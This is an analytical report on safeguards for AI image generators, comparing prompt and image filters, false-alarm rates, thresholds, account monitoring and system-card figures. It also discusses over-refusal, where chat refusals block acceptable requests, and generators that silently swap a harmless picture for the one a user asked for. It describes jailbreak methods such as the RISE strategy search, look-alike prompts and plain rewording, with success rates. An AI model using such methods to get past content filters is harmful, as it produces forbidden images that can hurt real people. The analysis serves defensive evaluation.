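OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares a prompt filter and an image filter on the same pictures. OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit forbidden content, generated pictures from them and had a grader model judge each picture ten times. For each picture judged by consensus to break the rules, OpenAI checked whether each filter alone would have caught it. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model works on the request first.

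| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt filter caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image filter caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| At least one filter caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Both filters missed | 27 pictures | 58 pictures |

The cases closest to a perception-guided attack are those in which the wording passed but the picture broke the rules. In standard mode, the image filter caught 129 of 156 such pictures (83%), and in thinking mode it caught 184 of 242 (76%). Across both modes, roughly one in five of these pictures still reached the user.

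The two filters also seem to make largely unrelated mistakes. If their misses were independent, 2.9% of the forbidden pictures would get past both filters in standard mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures are 3.9% and 12.5%. The four older filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* overlapped much more, so adding three of them to a word list achieved little.

One weakness of this test is that the grader is also a model. If the grader and the image filter both misclassify some harmful pictures as harmless, those pictures are left out of the 685, and the filter's true catch rate is lower than 87.3%.

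Kharlapenko and colleagues compared automatic judges with people. Members of their team labelled about 1,300 generated pictures, counting only explicit violations as positive. These are the results for nudity on two OpenAI models:

| Judge | DALL·E 3: correct flags | DALL·E 3: violations found | GPT-Image-2: correct flags | GPT-Image-2: violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 71% | 24% |
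| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with detailed criteria | 67% | 70% | 68% | 71% |

NudeNet, a small nudity detector, missed nearly every violation on DALL·E 3. InternVL2, an open vision-language model, found most violations, but two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Gemini, Google's commercial model, did best after the researchers had written strict criteria for it and revised them in trial runs, but it still missed about three in ten violations. These pictures had already passed at least one set of filters, since the services had returned them, and many came from attacks that search for borderline cases. A judge would do better on ordinary traffic than on pictures from an attacker.

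### False alarms at scale

An image filter can act only after the service has generated the picture and the user has waited for it. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives six seconds as the shortest time for the company's faster model at low quality. A prompt filter would save that time and computation on blocked requests, but most requests are harmless, so the larger burden of an image filter is having to examine every picture. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products, or about 6,600 a second.

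At that scale, even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 87.3% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In a million pictures, it would block 873 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so 92% of its blocks would be mistakes. In 4 billion pictures a week, it would wrongly block about 40 million. For even half of its blocks to be correct, it would have to wrongly block fewer than 0.09% of the harmless pictures. The one in 1,000 and the 1% are invented, but any service where harmful requests are rare has this problem.

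By moving the threshold, a service can miss fewer harmful pictures but block more harmless ones, or the reverse. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that checks text and pictures. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns a score for each category of harm as well as a yes-or-no flag, so developers can set their own threshold.

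Kharlapenko and colleagues show how much moderation depends on the cut-off, the score above which content is blocked. They used OpenAI's moderation to check both the prompts and the finished pictures of an open generator, FLUX.2, and retrained two older attacks against this setup with the cut-off for sexual content at 0.85. For the two attacks, 13.0% and 8.3% of the resulting pictures counted as successes. When the researchers lowered only the cut-off for finished pictures, to 0.05, both rates fell to zero. Training the attacks at 0.05 from the start didn't help, because they almost never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The team's own attack, RISE, still succeeded at 0.05 on about 3% of prompts in small runs.

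A strict cut-off appears to work well in that experiment, but it would also block any ordinary pictures that score between 0.05 and 0.85, and the experiment doesn't show how many do. Beach photographs and paintings of nudes are likely to fall in that range. A service for schoolchildren might accept losing all of them, but an art site couldn't.

OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether an uploaded photograph shows a child, and deliberately tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. As a result, it misclassifies some young-looking adults. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children, but only 80% of its "child" verdicts were right, and it recognised only 78% of the photorealistic adults. Few people would object to these errors when the aim is to protect children, but a filter equally cautious about red liquids that might be blood would block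 many pictures of drinks.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new one for detecting child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right, because the new tool would find about as many abusive images with 52 flags as the existing one does with 100.

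Outsiders can rarely make such calculations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers for this material, and that the makers have been reluctant to be the first to publish evidence of how well the classifiers work. The researchers welcomed OpenAI's release mainly because it included evaluation results.

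### When the rule depends on more than the picture

A filter that inspects only the picture can't detect harms that depend on context. Many of OpenAI's rules also depend on an image's purpose. OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic or fictional settings, and it allows hateful symbols in critical or educational ones. The image alone doesn't always show whether a swastika is meant for a history lesson.

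The obvious remedy is to have the filter check the prompt as well as the picture. OpenAI described the monitor for Images 2.0 as a model trained to reason about content policies. It says the monitor for Images 2.5 is also trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, and that the system now analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits.

An attacker can invent an acceptable purpose for a picture, just as a user can describe blood as paint. A service can limit the damage by treating the prompt as a possible reason to block a picture but never as a reason to allow one, though it would then refuse some requests from history teachers. It could also apply this rule only to the most serious content.

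### Safeguards that act before the picture exists

A prompt filter could try to predict the picture a prompt would produce, though Huang and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o to do that. OpenAI has moved some way towards such a filter. Images 2.0 used classifiers for the first check on a request, while Images 2.5 uses language models that compare the request with the policy. OpenAI doesn't give a separate catch rate for the new check.

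Better models won't remove the variation between pictures from the same prompt. If the mop prompt yields something like a dog 30% of the time, a prompt filter has to block all of these requests or none, even if it can predict that rate exactly. An image filter can block just those pictures.

Another option is to train the system to answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture. OpenAI says this training is why thinking mode produced fewer rule-breaking pictures than standard mode before filtering, 6.7% against 22.0%. After filtering, the difference nearly disappeared. Forbidden pictures that both filters missed made up 0.87% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The extra training mostly removed pictures that the filters would have caught anyway. The remaining ones were harder to catch, which probably also explains why the prompt filter's catch rate fell from 77.2%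 to 47.8% in thinking mode. A reasoning model will answer an openly forbidden request with a harmless picture more readily than it will a disguised one.

An outside test found a similar difference between two other commercial systems. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on a public benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 a rate of 40%. Nano Banana Pro rewrites prompts to produce safer pictures. Seedream either blocks a request or lets it through, and the pictures that get past its filters tend to be highly toxic. Rewriting therefore seems to make failures milder as well as rarer. But users may get something other than what they asked for without knowing why, and a count of wrongful refusals would not include these cases.

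Concept erasure works inside the generator, so it still protects open models after people delete the filters, but it works poorly on look-alikes. An image filter has another advantage for companies that run the model on their own servers, because they can update it in a day without changing the generator.

Adversarial training adds examples of known attacks to the training data so that the filter or generator learns to resist them. The evidence that it would help here is indirect. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that PGJ, SneakyPrompt and MACPrompt all had a zero success rate on DALL·E 3. If developers' patches explain this, known attacks are fairly easy to block. New attacks may be harder to block, because JANUS learned to get past a text classifier that stopped most of the older attacks' prompts.

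Training a prompt filter on look-alikes also has much the same drawback as banning them, since the filter learns to flag harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a mop.

### Watching the account

A service can also look for signs that a user is searching for a prompt that works. An attacker who tries hundreds of wordings produces refusals and near-repeats, a pattern that isn't visible in any single prompt. RISE, for example, made 2,500 requests to GPT-Image-2 when trying to produce nudity, three for each prompt. People confirmed a violation for 1.5% of the prompts, or about 13 of roughly 830.

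Suppose a service suspends an account after $k$ refusals. On each attempt, let $s$ be the chance of success and $r$ the chance of a refusal. In the remaining cases the user gets a harmless picture. The chance of at least one success before the suspension is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{r+s}\right)^k.$$

With $s = 1\%$, $r = 50\%$ and $k = 5$, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. The rule works much less well against someone who already has a good prompt. With $s = 50\%$ and $r = 20\%$, the chance is 99.8%. Both figures are for an attacker with one account. With ten accounts, the 9% rises to 63%.

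Honest users also get refusals. If a service wrongly refuses 0.7% of requests, a busy designer would reach five refusals after about 700 requests. A workable rule has to count only refusals within a short period, or send the account to a person for review.

PGJ is hard to detect with any such rule because it sends only one prompt. Account monitoring is therefore a defence against attacks that use feedback, which have been the most successful against current services.

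According to Newsroom America, OpenAI now warns people who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated detection with human review and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. OpenAI gives no figures on how often these measures interrupt a search for image jailbreaks.

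### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major version of its image generator. The March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generation is unusual in reporting both how often the system avoided producing forbidden pictures and how often it avoided refusing acceptable requests. OpenAI tested the filters alone, and then together with the chat model's ability to refuse.

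| Test set | Safe output: filters only | Safe output: with chat refusals | No over-refusal: filters only | No over-refusal: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by human testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic everyday prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

In the human testers' conversations, chat refusals cut the rate of unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If the first rate is a share of harmful requests and the second a share of acceptable ones, that is 16 fewer unsafe results per 1,000 harmful requests and 85 more refusals per 1,000 acceptable ones.

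Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is writing the prompts. The testers were trying to get past the safeguards, so even their acceptable requests probably sounded suspicious. On realistic prompts, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, but unsafe output also fell only slightly, from 7.1% to 6.8%. Surprisingly, the realistic prompts had the highest unsafe rate of the three sets, perhaps because openly adversarial requests are easier to recognise.

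In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written the week of the launch, OpenAI's lead for model behaviour said the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm, which gave it a reason to count refusals.

The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 have no score for over-refusal. They report only what happened to prompts that OpenAI wrote to elicit forbidden pictures. The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, divides the results into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. These are some of the figures for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, with the older version's unsafe rate for comparison:

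| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0: unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% was not statistically significant, although it is a reduction of a third. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits this design because both versions received the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which one version failed and the other didn't. If there were 15 such prompts, the older version might have failed on ten and the newer one on five. Two equally safe versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, as would 15 coin tosses. OpenAI required this probability to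 be below 5%, and no difference in unsafe pictures met that standard.

The counts in individual categories are even smaller. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts. If that was the number used, the apparent fourfold improvement is the difference between four pictures and one.

The statistically significant differences are less dramatic. The share of prompts that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, and the share that ended in a block fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. On this evidence, the clearest change from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is that slightly more adversarial prompts now produce a safe picture instead of being blocked.

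OpenAI's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content, and only 10.4% gave a safe picture, while the other categories gave safe pictures at least 73% of the time. The low unsafe rate for sexual content therefore comes almost entirely from blocking. Since every prompt in the set was meant to produce a forbidden picture, blocking was the right response, or at least an acceptable one. But the same safeguards also screen requests about anatomy, breastfeeding and classical sculpture, and without an over-refusal score nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those they block.

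OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The Images 2.5 results therefore describe the previous version.

### Results from outside the company

RISE comes from White Circle, where Kharlapenko and colleagues work. It searches for general strategies that can produce many prompts, whereas most attacks revise one prompt at a time. A language model proposes a strategy and writes prompts with it, the target service draws three pictures for each prompt, and a judge model scores them. The strategies that produced the highest scores then become the starting point for new ones.

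Because attempts rarely succeed on these services, RISE ranks each strategy by its few best results. An average over all attempts would mostly measure how well the strategy avoids the obvious filters. In a small test, ranking by the average instead cut the success rate from 2.9% to 0.9%. After 2,500 requests, RISE stops generating new strategies and sends another 1,500 requests using the five best.

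These are the success rates on three commercial models, counting a prompt as successful if at least one of its three pictures broke the rules:

| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People checked every success in the nudity category. For most of the other figures, the researchers multiplied the judge's success rate by the share of sampled flags that people confirmed. On GPT-Image-2, for example, the judge counted 38.1% of the violence prompts as successes, and the sample suggested that about half of these were real.

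The newer models aren't uniformly safer. GPT-Image-2 resisted nudity much better than DALL·E 3, but RISE's success rate for graphic violence was more than three times as high on GPT-Image-2 as on DALL·E 3. Part of that gap may come from the attack, since a different language model wrote the violence and self-injury prompts for DALL·E 3. Still, the pattern fits OpenAI's own figures, which show the safeguards blocking most sexual prompts but few violent ones.

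Violence also gives perception-guided attacks the most opportunity. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that success in these categories often depends on context, such as whether a red liquid looks like blood. Their annotators agreed less about violence than about nudity, and OpenAI permits much fictional violence, so some of the 19.1% may be pictures the company would have allowed.

The researchers said they would coordinate with the affected companies before publication. They are keeping the strategies, the final prompts and the unsafe pictures private.

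People also find failures without an automated search. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) that it had got around ChatGPT's safeguards to produce sexualised pictures of invented and real people. Mindgard says it found the problem on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. A report of this kind proves that a failure existed but gives no rate, so readers can't tell whether the failure was common, though one success can be enough to harm someone when the pictures are of real people.

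*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* reports success rates for plain rewording, with tests on Gemini, Qwen 2, Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Stable Diffusion tests compared several simple approaches with older automated attacks, using three safety checkers. An attack counted as a success if at least one of four pictures contained restricted content and got through. The best simple approach averaged 71.5%, and the best automated attack 86.6%. So on that model, a person rewording prompts by hand could achieve most of what an automated search did. However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is easy to attack, and the gap should be wider on services where simple rewording has mostly stopped working.

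### Why a fixed test and an adaptive attack disagree

OpenAI found unsafe pictures for 1% to 2% of its adversarial prompts, while RISE reached 19% for violence on a model whose name suggests it is the one behind Images 2.0. Both figures can be right because they average over different prompts.

Let $u(p)$ be the chance that prompt $p$ produces an unsafe picture that reaches the user. A fixed test with $n$ prompts reports

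$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(p_i).$$

An adaptive attacker also reports an average of $u$, but over prompts selected during the search because $u$ seemed high there. Suppose a service that bans dogs tests itself with 1,000 prompts. Ten of them mention mops and always get past the safeguards, and the other 990 never do. The service correctly reports a failure rate of 1%. An attacker who tries the same prompts in random order will reach the first mop prompt after about 91 attempts on average. If the attacker then writes only mop prompts, nearly all of them will succeed, and the attacker can correctly report a rate close to 100%. If the service's test set had contained no mop prompts, it would have reported 0% for the same safeguards.

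RISE tested real services in two stages. During the search, people confirmed nudity for 1.5% of prompts on GPT-Image-2 and 5.2% on DALL·E 3. When the program switched to its five best strategies, the rates rose to 3.3% and 13.3% because it sent different prompts.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how results are counted. RISE gives each prompt three attempts, so the share of individual pictures that break the rules is between a third of its reported rate and the full rate. For nudity on GPT-Image-2, that range is 1.1% to 3.3%. OpenAI's figure for sexual content on Images 2.0 is 2.07%, so the two results may agree. For graphic violence, the range is 6.4% to 19.1%, while OpenAI reports 1.93% for violence and gore, a difference that counting can't fully explain. Some of the rest could come from different definitions of violence, and some from safeguards in ChatGPT that are absent when developers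 access the model directly.

Two fixed tests can give different results for the same product. In April 2026, OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 implied that unsafe pictures got through in just under 0.9% of cases. In September, when Images 2.0 was the baseline for its successor, the figure was 1.64%. OpenAI warns that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the safeguards it tested, and that the automatic labels may contain errors.

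A fixed set of prompts is still better for comparing two versions of a product, because both face the same test. It becomes less useful as developers train on similar examples, because scores then improve faster than the safeguards do. An adaptive attack avoids this problem by searching for prompts that still work, but its success rate depends on the attacker's skill and budget. If the rate rises from one version to the next, the filter could be weaker or the search could be better. Running the same attack from scratch on each version, with the same number of requests, would mostly settle which. It would also show how many refusals an account collects before its first success, which neither the fixed-set score nor the adaptive success rate measures.
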